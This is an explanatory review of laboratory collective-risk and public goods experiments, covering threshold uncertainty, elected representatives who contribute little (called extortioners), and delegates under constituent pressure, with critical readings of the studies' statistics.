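# Representatives, teams and real negotiators in cooperation experiments

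## What is a collective-risk game, and why does it matter who plays it?

In a cooperation experiment, people play a simple game for real money while researchers observe whether they will give up some of it for the good of a group. Economists, psychologists and biologists use such games to study problems that no country can solve alone, especially climate change, because a laboratory lets them change one rule at a time. Most players are students who decide alone and for themselves, whereas the officials who negotiate treaties act for others, settle their positions in delegations and often have years of experience. In a smaller number of experiments, elected representatives, teams, climate negotiators, diplomats and politicians have played similar games so that researchers could find out whether the student results hold for them too.

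### From the public goods game to the collective-risk game

The oldest tool in this field is the public goods game. Each player starts with a sum of money, the endowment, and splits it between a private account and a common one. The experimenter multiplies the common account and shares it out equally among all players, including those who put nothing in. With six players and a doubled common account, one contributed euro becomes two, and each player receives about 33 cents. The giver loses about 67 cents, while the group gains one euro. This holds whatever the others do, so a player who cares only about money gives nothing, and six such players miss the chance to double their endowments.

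People fear that climate change has a tipping point beyond which the damage is sudden and large, and this game has no equivalent. In 2008 the biologist Manfred Milinski and colleagues built the collective-risk game around that fear. In it, people pay to prevent a loss. Six players receive 40 euros each. In each of ten rounds, every player gives 0, 2 or 4 euros to a climate account without talking to the others, and then everybody sees what each player gave. Contributions are not refunded, whatever the outcome. If the account holds at least 120 euros at the end, the players keep whatever is left of their 40. If it holds less, they lose what is left with a probability that they knew from the start. The 120 euros are the target (many papers call it the threshold), and an equal division of it, 20 euros per player, is the fair share.

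*Principles of Cooperation in Threshold Collective Action Problems*, a laboratory study of 624 participants by Schröder, Krutaj and Gächter, compared the plain public goods game with versions that had a target. Adding a target raised contributions, and adding a loss for missing it raised them further.

Milinski and colleagues ran their game at three loss probabilities. No group reached the target when the risk was 10%, and one in ten did when it was 50%. At 90%, half of the groups succeeded and the rest came close. *Cooperation studies of catastrophe avoidance*, a review by Hurlstone, Wang and colleagues (2016), reports these results and concludes that people must perceive a high risk before they will avert a disaster together, though even a high risk does not guarantee success.

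### What a player stands to gain

Part of that pattern comes from the payoffs alone. Suppose that in the 90% version a player's five partners will give 100 euros between them. If the player gives 20, the group reaches its target of 120 and the player keeps 20 for certain. If the player gives nothing, the group misses the target and the player has a 10% chance of keeping 40 euros, which is worth 4 on average. Giving 18 is worse still, since the group misses the target anyway. So 20 is the best reply, and when all six give 20, nobody can gain by changing only their own contribution.

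If the partners give nothing, anything a player gives is wasted, because one player can contribute at most 40 of the 120 euros needed. The best reply is to give nothing too and hope for the 10% chance of keeping the money. "Nobody gives" is therefore as stable as "everyone gives 20", although it leaves each player with 4 euros on average instead of 20. Game theorists call such a stable outcome a Nash equilibrium. A game with a good equilibrium and a bad one is partly a problem of coordination because, unlike in the public goods game, each player's best choice depends on what they expect the others to do.

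The same calculation for the other loss probabilities gives a different picture of the 2008 results.

| Loss probability | Groups reaching the target in 2008 | Average left per player if all give 20 | Average left per player if nobody gives | Shortfall above which one player no longer gains by covering it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0% | 20 euros | 36 euros | 4 euros |
| 50% | 10% | 20 euros | 20 euros | 20 euros |
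| 90% | 50% | 20 euros | 4 euros | 36 euros |

At 10% risk, groups were better off missing the target, so missing it was reasonable. At 50%, the two outcomes are worth the same on average, though a cautious player should prefer a sure 20 euros to a coin toss for 40. Only the 90% version really tests cooperation, and it is puzzling that half of the groups in it failed to reach the target.

Fear that the others would give nothing does not explain the failures very well. If the partners will give either their full 100 euros or nothing, a player who gives 20 keeps 20 euros in the first case and 2 on average in the second. A player who gives nothing keeps 4 on average in both cases. A player interested only in average earnings should therefore give if the chance that the partners contribute is greater than one in nine. The failed groups also came close to 120 euros, which suggests disagreement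 over who should cover the last few euros more than a collapse of trust.

The rules allow that quarrel because equal shares are only one way to reach 120 euros. If two players give nothing and the other four give 30 each, the four keep 10 euros apiece. That is unfair, but it is more than 4, so this outcome is also stable. If three players give nothing, the other three would have to give everything they have, so they do better to stop contributing. A player who refuses to give more can therefore rely on the others to make up the difference, as long as they are still better off doing so. Researchers call it extortion when a player steadily contributes less than the others in this way.

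Milinski and Innocenti (2026), in *Climate extreme events and climate change are enforced by extortionate freeriders*, looked for extortion among 540 students in Nottingham. Thirty groups played the 90% game in its original form, with pounds instead of euros. Of their 180 members, 65 gave less than the fair share of 20 pounds, but most groups still reached the target because others gave more. A player's first-round contribution was a good predictor of their total. Milinski and Innocenti label all 65 low givers extortioners, which may be too broad because it includes people who fell one small step short. The people who covered the gap were not always calculating either. In one successful group with four low givers, a player contributed all 40 pounds and earned nothing from the game.

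An experiment by Tavoni and colleagues in 2011, also described in the 2016 review by Hurlstone and colleagues, provides better evidence that coordination matters. The loss probability was 50%, and players in some groups could make non-binding announcements of how much they intended to give. Announcements raised the share of successful groups from 50% to 70% when players had equal endowments, and from 20% to 60% when endowments were unequal. Because the announcements didn't change the payoffs, they must have changed what players expected of one another or made players feel obliged to keep their word.

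Even without announcements, half of the equal groups in that experiment succeeded, compared with a tenth in the 2008 experiment at the same loss probability. Much of the difference is probably due to a rule that had the computer make every equal player give 2 euros in each of the first three rounds. After that, reaching the target left each player with 20 euros, while contributing nothing more left 17 on average.

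Success rates vary between laboratories. Luo, de Boer and colleagues (2025), in *Cooperative climate action under background risk*, ran the game in Bonn, mostly with students, and replaced the 90% chance of losing everything with a sure loss of 90%. The average loss is the same, but 15 of the 17 groups in the basic version reached the target. The finding that half of groups succeed comes from one experiment and is not a general fact about people.

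### When nobody knows where the target lies

In the games so far, everybody knows that 120 is enough. Climate scientists cannot give negotiators a figure like that, and experimenters have studied what happens without one. Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, summarize earlier work as finding that groups cope well with uncertainty about the size of the loss, but that cooperation collapses when they do not know what the target is. Dannenberg, Löschel and colleagues (2015), in *On the provision of public goods with probabilistic and ambiguous thresholds*, found that uncertainty about the target did the most harm when players did not even know the odds of each possible target.

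In *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025) recruited 240 students and staff at the University of Western Australia. Groups of six could exchange proposals and pledges, and a group that missed the target lost 90% of its remaining money. Groups that knew the target was 120 dollars had a 90% chance of avoiding the loss. When the target could lie anywhere from 0 to 240 dollars, the chance fell to 42%.

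The incentives explain why. With a known target, the last few dollars determine whether the group reaches it. If the target could instead be anywhere from 0 to 240 dollars, one more dollar raises the chance of safety by only one in 240. For a player with 20 dollars left, in a group that has given 120, that increase is worth about 7.5 cents, while keeping the dollar is worth 55 cents on average. This brings back much of the temptation of the public goods game, because each player gains by giving less unless the group as a whole gives very little.

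Better information halfway through the game helped only when it was very precise. Narrowing the range to between 108 and 132 dollars raised the chance of avoiding the loss to 61%, though the rise could be luck, since each condition had only ten groups. Narrowing it to between 84 and 156 dollars had no effect.

A larger follow-up qualifies these results. Hurlstone, White and Newell, in *Sensitivity of collective action to early-warning signals of shifting climate tipping points*, recruited 750 people online and put them in groups of five, with 25 groups in each condition. When the target was 100 tokens, half of the group's money, every group that knew the target reached it, and 80% of groups that knew only that it was between 50 and 150 gave at least 100. When the target was 150, 64% of groups that knew the target reached it, and 28% of groups that knew only that it was between 100 and 200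 gave at least 150. Uncertainty seems to do the most harm when the target is high, but many groups miss a high target even when they know exactly what it is.

### Students and delegations

The arithmetic is the same for any players who care only about their own average earnings, but real players depart from it, sometimes by a lot. In the Australian experiment, where the target could lie anywhere from 0 to 240 dollars, a group of purely self-interested players would give about 11 dollars in total. The actual groups gave 101 on average, close to the 107 that would have been best for all six players together. They gave more because of their ideas of fairness and their guesses about one another, so groups made up of other people might give less or more.

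Yet the players are usually students. In *How well do economic games model collective climate action?*, Martin, Timmons and Lunn (2026) reviewed 165 studies, 53 of which dealt with international treaties. Students were the only players in 92 of the 165 studies, while 21 studies drew on groups such as policy-makers or people in communities affected by climate change. If each player represents a country, a student takes the place of a treaty delegation, and the two differ in at least three ways.

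A student who gives 20 euros takes home 20 euros less. A representative spends the money of constituents, the people he or she represents, who also suffer the loss if the talks fail. It is easier to be generous with other people's money, but also easier to be stubborn when those people are watching and can send somebody else next time. Constituents may prefer a representative who leaves other countries to make up the shortfall. Milinski and colleagues later tested this possibility by having groups elect the people who played for them.

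A delegation is also a team, whose members must reach one joint decision and then act as a single player. A member who has worked out that covering the gap leaves 20 and walking away leaves 4 can explain this to the rest, and a member who distrusts the other side can talk them out of covering it. The six players in the laboratory are separate parties with separate accounts, and they can't have these discussions because each sits alone at a screen.

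Finally, its members are selected and experienced professionals. The people who rise to lead a delegation may have been unusual to begin with, and years of bargaining may separately have changed them. Students typically play the game for the first time, under a pseudonym, with strangers, and for modest sums (the average payment in the Australian experiment was about 20 dollars, including the show-up fee). Negotiators know many of their counterparts and have seen which of them keep their pledges. Recruiting older players does not close this gap. The average age in the online follow-up was almost 40, but few people on an online panel will have negotiated a treaty.

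These differences could change the level of cooperation, meaning how much people give or how often groups succeed. They could also change the treatment effect, meaning how much a change in the rules alters that level. Levels already vary among student samples, as Bonn and the 2008 experiment show, so there is little reason to expect a delegation to match any of them. Experiments have repeatedly found that an uncertain target harms cooperation, though the size of the effect varies. Professionals might well give more or less than students and still do better when they know the target.

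The question matters for AI because researchers have begun to describe its spread as a collective-risk dilemma. *The Conditional Value of Costly Information in Collective-Risk Dilemmas* (Fernández Domingos, Ichinose and colleagues, 2026) lists it alongside climate change and pandemics, and cites the laboratory findings on uncertain targets in support of its model. If governments negotiate limits on AI without knowing where the danger begins, some of the advice they receive may rest on experiments in which students decided what to do with 40 euros. The quality of that advice will depend on whether officials respond to the rules of an agreement as those students did.

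## What happens when groups elect representatives to play the collective-risk game?

In *Humans choose representatives who enforce cooperation in social dilemmas through extortion* (2016), Milinski, Hilbe and colleagues had the players of a collective-risk game represent constituents. They knew of no earlier experiment on how representatives behave in a social dilemma. They concluded that voters tend to pick representatives who contribute little, and that these low contributors then get the others to contribute more, so that everybody gains and the low contributors gain the most. The evidence for the first claim is moderately good, but the second depends heavily on how the researchers labelled their players.

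### The three versions of the game

The researchers recruited 630 undergraduates at five German universities and formed 45 groups, 15 for each of three versions of the game. Every version had ten rounds and a 90% chance of losing everything if the group missed the target. In the first version, groups of six played under the 2008 rules, with 40 euros each and a target of 120. In the second, groups of 18 played with 40 euros each and a target of 360. In the third, 18 members formed six "countries" of three, and one representative per country played with its combined 120 euros. Each representative could give 0, 6 or 12 euros a round, the target was again 360, and all 18 members saw what every representative gave. If the group reached the target, the three members of each country split its remaining money equally.

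The incentives per person are the same in all three versions. A representative who gives the fair share of 60 euros leaves the country with 60, or 20 for each member, and a participant in a six-player group who gives 20 also keeps 20. If representatives behave differently from individuals, their own earnings can't explain the difference.

Each group played three games, with new money each time. Players kept their pseudonyms, so they could recognise one another across games. In game 1 a computer picked the representatives at random. After games 1 and 2 the members of each country voted on whether to keep their representative or send somebody else. In all but the first four groups, everyone wrote a pledge of up to 500 characters before voting, describing how they would play if elected, and only their own country could read it. Voters also knew what all six representatives had contributed. When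 no candidate had a majority, which happened in 9% of cases, the computer picked the winner at random.

### Contributions and success

In game 1, nine of the 15 six-player groups reached the target (60%), against five of the 18-player groups and five of the groups with representatives (33% each). Milinski and colleagues describe the six players as twice as successful as the six representatives. But if the two versions were equally likely to succeed, a gap this large would occur about one time in four (P = 0.27 in a two-sided Fisher's exact test). The amounts contributed are better evidence because they hold more information than whether a group reached the target. Relative to the target, the six representatives gave less than the six players, and chance alone would produce a gap that large only about 2% of the time (P = 0.019).

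Nobody had voted yet, so elections can't explain this difference. Milinski and colleagues attribute it to the role of representative, which earlier psychological research had linked to a more competitive attitude. If the representatives knew a vote was coming, some may also have been trying to please their constituents.

In games 2 and 3, total contributions no longer differed significantly between the versions. The only significant rise from one game to the next was among the representatives, between games 1 and 2 (P = 0.026), when elected representatives replaced randomly chosen ones. If elections mainly brought in people who give little, contributions should have fallen at that point. Growing experience may have outweighed the effect of the vote, but the experiment can't separate the two because no group kept random representatives for all three games. Over all three games, representatives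 still gave less than the six individual players (P = 0.006).

The table gives the number of groups, out of 15, in which players who gave more than the fair share fully made up the low contributors' shortfall.

| Version | Game 1 | Game 2 | Game 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six players | 9 | 9 | 13 |
| 18 players | 5 | 7 | 7 |
| Six representatives | 4 | 9 | 10 |

These groups also reached the target. The only other group to do so was a fifth group of representatives, in game 1. Their game was presumably the only one of all 135 in which nobody gave less than the fair share.

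In game 3, ten groups with representatives succeeded, compared with seven groups in which all 18 people decided for themselves. Milinski and colleagues speak of a "representatives' advantage" that might be much greater in real countries, but this difference is weak evidence for one (P = 0.46). The comparison also changes two things at once, because electing representatives cuts the number of decision-makers from 18 to six and makes those six act for others. When six people acted only for themselves, 13 groups succeeded, so any advantage over the groups of 18 probably comes from having fewer decision-makers. In the Max Planck Society's press release about the experiment, *Voters prefer to be represented by extortioners* (2016), Milinski concluded that "G8 is better than G20". The experiment didn't test this directly, because no group had more than six representatives.

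### Whom the voters chose

Milinski and colleagues call players "selfish" if they give less than the fair share and "fair" if they give at least that much. The proportion of selfish players was higher among representatives than in six-player groups (P = 0.01). It was also higher than in the 18-player groups, though the evidence for this difference was weaker (P = 0.06).

Voters had some part in this. After game 1, the representatives who kept their seats had contributed less than those who lost them (P = 0.01). After game 2 there was only a tendency in that direction. Candidates who pledged to give less than the others, or less than the fair share, were more common among the winners than among all candidates, but the difference was significant only after game 2 (P = 0.007). Two of these four tests gave clear results, which is more than chance would normally produce. Voters therefore probably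 did prefer representatives who gave less, though the preference can't have been very strong.

Pledges helped voters predict what representatives would do. After both elections, representatives who had promised to give little gave less than those who had promised a fair contribution. Of the 42 selfish representatives whom voters re-elected, 34 were selfish again in the next game.

People's votes depended on their own pledges. Selfish voters gave 71.3% of their votes to selfish candidates and 10.1% to fair ones. Fair voters gave 78.9% to fair candidates and 14.6% to selfish ones. The remaining votes went to people whom the researchers could not classify. Most people who were willing to pay their share therefore wanted a representative who would pay it too. The press release's headline is true of one part of the electorate at most. Its text also exaggerates by stating that players in most cases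 elected candidates who promised less than their fair share. The published result is only that such candidates won more often than would be expected from their numbers.

Both loyalty figures may be too high as a measure of what voters look for in others, because voters could apparently vote for themselves. Each voter saw the pledges of all three members of the country, with a button next to each. A selfish player who votes for themselves counts as a selfish voter choosing a selfish candidate.

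Some fair voters seem to have helped elect the extra selfish representatives, since about one in seven of fair voters' votes went to a selfish candidate. If selfish voters were a minority and everyone had voted only for their own type, majority voting in countries of three would have made selfish representatives rarer than selfish voters, not more common. The fair voters who chose selfish candidates may have expected a hard bargainer to get them a better deal, or they may have preferred the person who had already earned them more.

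### How extortion can pay

To explain why anyone would vote for such a representative, Milinski and colleagues turned to a theory about the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which two players repeatedly choose whether to cooperate or defect. In *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2016), each player gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 point if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 points and the other gets nothing.

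In 2012 William Press and Freeman Dyson proved that one player can fix a linear relation between the two players' average payoffs, whatever the other player does. They called the strategies that do this zero-determinant strategies, after a step in the proof. In the notation of *Unbending strategies shepherd cooperation and suppress extortion in spatial populations* (2024), the extortionate ones enforce π_X − P = χ(π_Y − P), where π_X is the extortioner's average payoff, π_Y the opponent's, P the payoff when both defect, and χ a number greater than 1. If χ = 3, the extortioner's gain over the mutual-defection payoff is three times the opponent's.

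One such strategy never cooperates after the opponent has defected. It cooperates 69% of the time after both players cooperated, and 54% of the time after only the opponent cooperated. Against it, an opponent earns 1 point a round by always defecting and about 1.9 by always cooperating, in which case the extortioner earns 3.7. Opponents who care only about their own score should therefore always cooperate, although the extortioner gets most of the benefit.

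Milinski and colleagues applied the idea to the collective-risk game. Their extortioner gives nothing in the first round. In each later round, it contributes a fixed fraction, s, of the other players' average contribution in the previous round, where s is less than 1. Over many rounds, the extortioner's total comes to about s times the average total of the others.

Suppose N players each have an endowment of E, and the N − 1 players other than the extortioner want to reach the target T. If each of them gives a, they contribute (N − 1) × a in total, and the extortioner adds s × a. The group reaches the target when (N − 1 + s) × a = T, so each of the others must give T/(N − 1 + s) and keeps the rest. If they give nothing, the extortioner also gives nothing, and each player keeps (1 − p) × E on average, where p is the probability of loss.

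In the six-player game, with 40 euros each, a target of 120 and a 90% risk, the sums are as follows.

| Fraction s | Each of the other five gives | Each of the other five keeps | Extortioner gives | Extortioner keeps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 24 euros | 16 euros | 0 euros | 40 euros |
| 0.5 | 21.8 euros | 18.2 euros | 10.9 euros | 29.1 euros |
| 1 (no extortion) | 20 euros | 20 euros | 20 euros | 20 euros |

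If the other five give nothing, they keep 4 euros each on average. Even against somebody who contributes nothing at all, they do far better by paying 24 and keeping 16. (The extortioner reacts one round late and so never matches what the others give in the last round, which makes the exact figures slightly different.)

This result depends on a high risk. At a 60% risk, five players who face a complete free-rider keep 16 euros on average whether they pay or not. At 50%, giving nothing is as good on average as an equal split, so no form of extortion can work. Hilbe also said in the press release that extortion works best when a lot is at stake.

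The definition of extortion is wide enough to include the player in the first row of the table, who has s = 0 and never gives anything, whatever the others do. In the prisoner's dilemma nobody would call that extortion, because the opponent of a constant defector gains nothing by cooperating. In the collective-risk game the group has a target to reach, so the others gain by making up the shortfall even if the free-rider ignores them. Plain free-riding and calculated extortion can therefore look exactly alike.

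### What the proof leaves open

The proof shows that the other five players' best *joint* reply is to pay, but each of them decides alone. If four of them give 24 euros, the fifth should too, since that leaves the fifth with 16 euros instead of 4. But İriş, Lee and Tavoni (2019), in *Delegation and Public Pressure in a Threshold Public Goods Game*, point out that in such games everyone giving nothing is also an equilibrium. An extortioner does not remove this equilibrium, so it is too strong to say that extortion "enforces" cooperation.

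The free-rider is under pressure too. If the other five stop at 20 euros each, the free-rider does better by paying the missing 20 euros than by letting the group fail. The model assumes that the extortioner follows a fixed rule and never yields. With real people, the outcome depends on who can hold out longer and who believes that the other will.

The experiment's rules help a stubborn player a little. Nobody can give more than 4 euros a round, so a player who has given nothing for six rounds can add at most 16 euros in the remaining four. The others then know that this player can't reach the fair share. Fixed pseudonyms may also have helped, because a player who held out in game 1 had a reputation for it in game 2.

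If one of 18 players gives nothing, each of the other 17 has to pay 21.2 euros instead of 20 and keeps 18.8. Extortion by one person therefore costs each victim less than in a group of six, and the proof applies here as well. Yet the 18-player groups were the worst at making up the shortfall. Milinski and colleagues suggest that it is harder to influence individuals in a large group. *Zero-Determinant Strategies in the Iterated Public Goods Game* (2014) likewise finds that the more players there are, the harder it is for one of them to secure a fixed multiple of what the others gain. But according to a formula in *Zero-determinant alliances in multiplayer social dilemmas* (2014), the highest multiple that one player can enforce with a doubled common account falls only from 2.5 in a group of six to about 2.1 in a group of 18. Both results are for games without a target, but a target need not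 change much, since *Exerting Control in Repeated Social Dilemmas with Thresholds* (2021) found that requiring a minimum number of cooperators restricts extortion in a public goods game only when the multiplier is small. A more likely reason for the failures is that 17 people find it harder than five to settle who will pay the extra money.

### Did the low contributors extort anything?

Milinski and colleagues identified extortion by three signs, which are looser than a test of whether players followed the formula: the player earns more than the others by giving less, the others do best by making up the difference, and the player behaves this way consistently from game to game. They pooled all three versions to compare selfish and fair players, so the comparison may show something about selfish players in general, but it doesn't show that extortion is particular to elected representatives.

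Selfish players' higher earnings are not evidence that they influenced anyone, because the earnings follow from defining "selfish" as giving less than 20 euros. In a successful group, everyone keeps 40 euros minus what they gave, so a selfish player must earn more than one who gave 20 or more. In a failed group, the selfish player also has more left, if anyone gets to keep anything.

The second sign has a similar problem. Milinski and colleagues report that selfish players "successfully drive" fair ones to compensate in 73 of the 135 games, or 54%. But a group with selfish members reaches its target exactly when the others' extra contributions cover the shortfall. The 73 cases are therefore all the successful groups that had selfish members, and they would be counted even if the fair players were not reacting to those members.

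Milinski and colleagues also checked whether fair players gave more where the shortfall was larger. Fair players did so in the six-player groups in games 2 and 3 and among the representatives in game 3, but not in the 18-player groups. This comparison is more informative, though the result is again partly arithmetic, because the extra contributions equal the shortfall in every group that ends up at exactly 120 euros. Players saw all contributions after each round and may just have been aiming for 120 euros.

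Two of the six-player groups in game 1 differed in ways the averages hide. In one, three selfish players gave 44 euros between them instead of 60, and the other three gave 76, about 25 each. Those three still kept almost 15 euros on average, so making up the shortfall was worth it. In the other group, five selfish players gave 80 euros in total and the only fair player gave 22. Rescuing the group would have taken that player's entire 40 euros, leaving nothing to take home, so refusing was sensible.

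The evidence on consistency is more solid. In the groups without representatives, a player's contributions in one game were correlated with those in the next, and most re-elected selfish representatives stayed selfish. One would expect stable behaviour from an extortioner, but also from someone who is stingy or distrusts the others. Within a game, however, selfish representatives did change their behaviour, giving more towards the end than at the beginning, as did fair ones. This would fit an extortioner who matches a fraction of rising contributions, or a free-rider who gets nervous as the last round approaches.

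The best evidence for extortion is how contributions changed over the three games. Fair players raised theirs (P = 0.006), selfish players did not (P = 0.66), and the two trends differed significantly (P = 0.03). Both kinds of player earned more as a result, and the gap between them grew. Milinski and colleagues infer that many fair players learned to cooperate even more in response to extortioners. They add that the number of selfish representatives in a group was unrelated to what each fair representative gave in game 1 but clearly related to it in game 3.

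That pattern is real, but the selfish players may not have caused it. People may learn from one failure that somebody has to pay more, whoever is to blame. The labels may also distort the trends. If researchers classify players anew in each game, as the count of representatives who "remain" selfish suggests, a player who raises their contribution from 18 euros to 22 moves from the selfish group to the fair one. The selfish group's average can then stay flat even though some of its former members have become more generous.

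Settling this would require groups without selfish players, and only one of the 135 games had such a group. Milinski and colleagues acknowledge this. They conclude that extortion helps to prevent dangerous climate change, but they are comparing their selfish players with hypothetical ones who give too little without extorting. The extortioners don't help anyone compared with players who each give 20 euros. A better test would put computer players in the groups, have them give a fixed fraction of what the others give, and vary that fraction to see whether people give more or less.

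According to the press release, 40% of the players were extortioners. For the reasons above, that figure is better read as the share who gave less than 20 euros. Milinski said it was probably an upper limit for the general population, because too many extortioners in one group would block any agreement.

### When people refuse to give in

Researchers have already used computer players this way in the prisoner's dilemma. In *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner's dilemma*, Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski (2014) had 60 students play 60 rounds against a program without telling them what they were playing against. Some programs were extortionate. Others were generous, meaning that they also rewarded cooperation but never earned more than their opponent. Although both kinds gave students a similar financial reason to cooperate, students cooperated in only 34% of rounds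 against the extortionate programs, compared with 68% against the generous ones. The extortionate programs beat their opponents but earned less than the generous programs.

The students were paying to punish extortion. A student who cooperated ten percentage points less against the most extortionate program lost about 1.1 cents a round and cost the program 2.9 cents. In the collective-risk game, punishment is no more expensive relative to the loss it inflicts. If four players have given 24 euros each and a fifth refuses to pay anything because the sixth is a free-rider, the refusal costs the fifth player 12 euros on average and the free-rider 36. But the stakes are much higher, players cannot punish a little at a time, and the four who contributed lose about 14 euros each. Milinski and colleagues also suspect that their players tolerated extortion because resisting it would have put everything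 at risk.

People also resist extortion less when resistance is pointless. Wang and colleagues repeated the computer experiment with 256 students, varied its length, and told half of them that their opponent was a machine. Extortion earned more than generosity, 2.9 points a round against 2.3, only when students knew this and played for 500 rounds. When they knew but played for 60 rounds, the two strategies did equally well, and when they did not know, generosity earned more at either length. The climate game lasted only ten rounds and the opponents were human, so it lacked both conditions that made people yield in the prisoner's dilemma. If extortion worked there, it was because of the target and the threat of losing everything.

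Without such a threat, people seem to need some other reason to extort. Becks and Milinski (2019), in *Extortion strategies resist disciplining when higher competitiveness is rewarded with extra gain*, had 102 biology students play 49 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma in pairs. In some pairs, a player who finished at least 10% ahead of the partner could win a bonus of 10 euros. Becks and Milinski found no extortioners in the pairs without a bonus. In the pairs with a bonus, they found 19 players who behaved much like extortioners and did not give in when their partners retaliated. These players earned less from the game itself than the generous players in the pairs without a bonus, and only the extra 10 euros made their behaviour worthwhile. Becks and Milinski identified the 19 partly by the fact that they had finished ahead, so the number is weaker evidence than the comparison of earnings.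 The representatives in the 2016 study had no bonus and shared everything equally with their constituents, so they had less motive to extort than a politician whose career benefits from beating the other side.

Unequal power can have the same effect as a bonus. In *Asymmetric Power Boosts Extortion in an Economic Experiment*, Hilbe, Hagel and Milinski (2016) let one student play the prisoner's dilemma against two partners at once. In one version, this student could also replace a partner every ten rounds with someone who was waiting and earning nothing. Of the 29 students with that power, 13 became extortioners, compared with one of the 17 without it. The extortioners made 27.1 cents per interaction and their partners 16.1, whereas both sides made 22.1 cents when the powerful student did not extort. In the climate game, representatives could not replace one another, and only their constituents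 could dismiss them. The result supports the idea that people extort when they can, but it has no direct bearing on elections.

*Human players manage to extort more than the mutual cooperation payoff* (D'Arcangelo, Andreozzi and Faillo, 2021) comes closest to explaining the climate result, although it used a different game. In its trust game, only one of the two players could extort the other. When partners could see how often this player had cooperated in all earlier rounds, 10 of 29 such players earned more than they would have from steady mutual cooperation. When partners could see only the player's last move, none of 27 did, although many tried. The equilibria differ because a partner who knows the full record can tolerate a player who cooperates three times out of four and punish one who cooperates less often, while a partner who sees only a single defection can't tell the two players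 apart.

The collective-risk game resembles the version in which extortion succeeded. Everyone sees every contribution, and it is an equilibrium for some players to pay 24 euros while one pays nothing. It is therefore quite plausible that some selfish players got others to pay for them, though we can't tell from the 2016 data how often this happened.

*Steering control of payoff-maximizing players in adaptive learning dynamics* (2023) also describes the opposite kind of player, one who is "unbending" and insists on fairness. Against such a player in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, an extortioner can do better by being fair. A country could elect somebody like that to a climate summit, but it would risk losing everything if the other side were just as stubborn. Most fair voters in the German experiment chose fair candidates, but many of their representatives gave way, and their constituents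 paid their own share and part of somebody else's.

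## When does delegation raise cooperation, and when does it lower it?

In the first game of the German experiment, before anybody had voted, representatives gave less than people who played for themselves. They may have given less because they were spending other people's money, or because those people could see their choices. İriş and colleagues ran a similar game in Korea with and without an audience of constituents, and found a clear drop in contributions only with the audience. Other economists have found that groups contribute far more once they elect somebody to decide for them. These results conflict less than they seem to, because where elections helped, the winner's decision bound people who would otherwise have taken advantage of one another, whereas the Korean delegates faced rivals they couldn't bind.

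### Deciding in front of one's constituents

The 224 participants were undergraduates at Sogang University. They played in groups of four teams, and each team had 120 laboratory dollars. Each group's target was 240 dollars, so each team's fair share was 60. A group that missed the target lost 90% of its remaining money with a probability of 55%, 75% or 95%, depending on the round.

İriş and colleagues ran eight groups in each of three versions. In one version, each "team" was a single person. In another, teams of three elected a delegate by majority vote, and the four delegates decided in a separate room without hearing from their constituents. In the version with public pressure, each delegate's two constituents sat behind the delegate. They couldn't see what the delegate wrote, but each sent a note suggesting how much to give, which the delegate was free to ignore. Team members split their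 earnings equally, and the exchange rate gave each of them as much at stake as a person who played alone. Delegates served for the whole session, so none faced re-election.

Whether giving pays depends on the probability of loss, p. If the other three teams give 60 dollars each, a team that also gives 60 keeps 60 for certain. A team that gives nothing keeps 120 dollars if the loss doesn't happen and 12 if it does, an average of 120 − 108p. Giving therefore pays when p is at least 60/108, or about 56%. The 55% risk is just below that threshold.

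But no team can be sure that the others will give enough. If they fall short, a team that gave 60 dollars keeps 60 × (1 − 0.9p) on average, and a team that gave nothing keeps twice as much. A team should therefore give 60 only if it thinks the chance of the others delivering their 180 dollars is at least (1 − 0.9p)/(0.9p). This minimum chance is 48% at a 75% risk and 17% at a 95% risk.

Over six rounds, groups of single players gave about 166 dollars on average. Groups whose delegates sat in a separate room gave about 17 dollars less, a difference that could easily be chance. When the constituents were present and sent notes, groups gave about 51 dollars less than the single players, a gap that chance would rarely produce (P < 0.01). The 34-dollar gap between the two kinds of delegation is less certain, with eight groups in each version.

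In the first three rounds, everybody knew the target was 240. In the last three, it was either 190 or 290, with equal odds. The table gives average amounts per team in laboratory dollars.

| Target | Probability of loss | Delegates in a separate room | Delegates with constituents present | What those constituents suggested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 240 | 55% | 21.5 | 19.2 | 25.5 |
| 240 | 75% | 39.3 | 35.3 | 39.0 |
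| 240 | 95% | 52.9 | 49.6 | 49.3 |
| 190 or 290 | 55% | 22.7 | 10.0 | 26.6 |
| 190 or 290 | 75% | 37.1 | 25.0 | 44.0 |
| 190 or 290 | 95% | 50.2 | 33.9 | 53.0 |

The two kinds of delegation differ by about 13 dollars per group when the target is known and by about 55 dollars when it is uncertain. Public pressure may lower cooperation mainly when nobody knows how much is enough. But the rounds with an uncertain target always came last, so the effect may also have grown with time.

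When the target was uncertain, delegates gave 17 to 19 dollars less than their constituents' average suggestion. The constituents suggested about as much, on average, as constituents in the other version privately thought was right.

### Following the lower suggestion

Each delegate in the room with constituents received two suggestions, and the lower one seems to have had more influence. Delegates gave about 34 cents more for each extra dollar in the lower suggestion and about 14 cents more for each extra dollar in the higher one, though the second effect is too small to distinguish from zero. At least one constituent suggested giving nothing in 93 of the 192 decisions, and the delegate gave nothing in 63 of those 93.

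The constituents' suggestions probably influenced the delegates who read them. İriş and colleagues also collected suggestions in the version with separate rooms but did not pass them on, and these had no measurable relation to what the delegates gave. If delegates and constituents had simply reasoned alike, suggestions and contributions would probably have been related there too. The result also holds without the two rounds at a 55% risk, in which giving nothing is good advice.

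Delegates may have listened more to the lower suggestion than to the higher one, but this is less certain. The two estimates have standard errors of about 12 and 8 cents, so the difference between them could be due to chance. Contributions were closer to the lower suggestion in 55% of decisions and to the higher one in 21%, but delegates who were inclined to give little anyway would produce the same pattern.

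İriş and colleagues also acknowledge that the constituents both entered the room and sent notes in the same version of the game. We therefore can't tell how much of the 51 dollars is due to each change. Two more versions would separate the effects, one with silent constituents in the room and one with constituents sending notes from next door.

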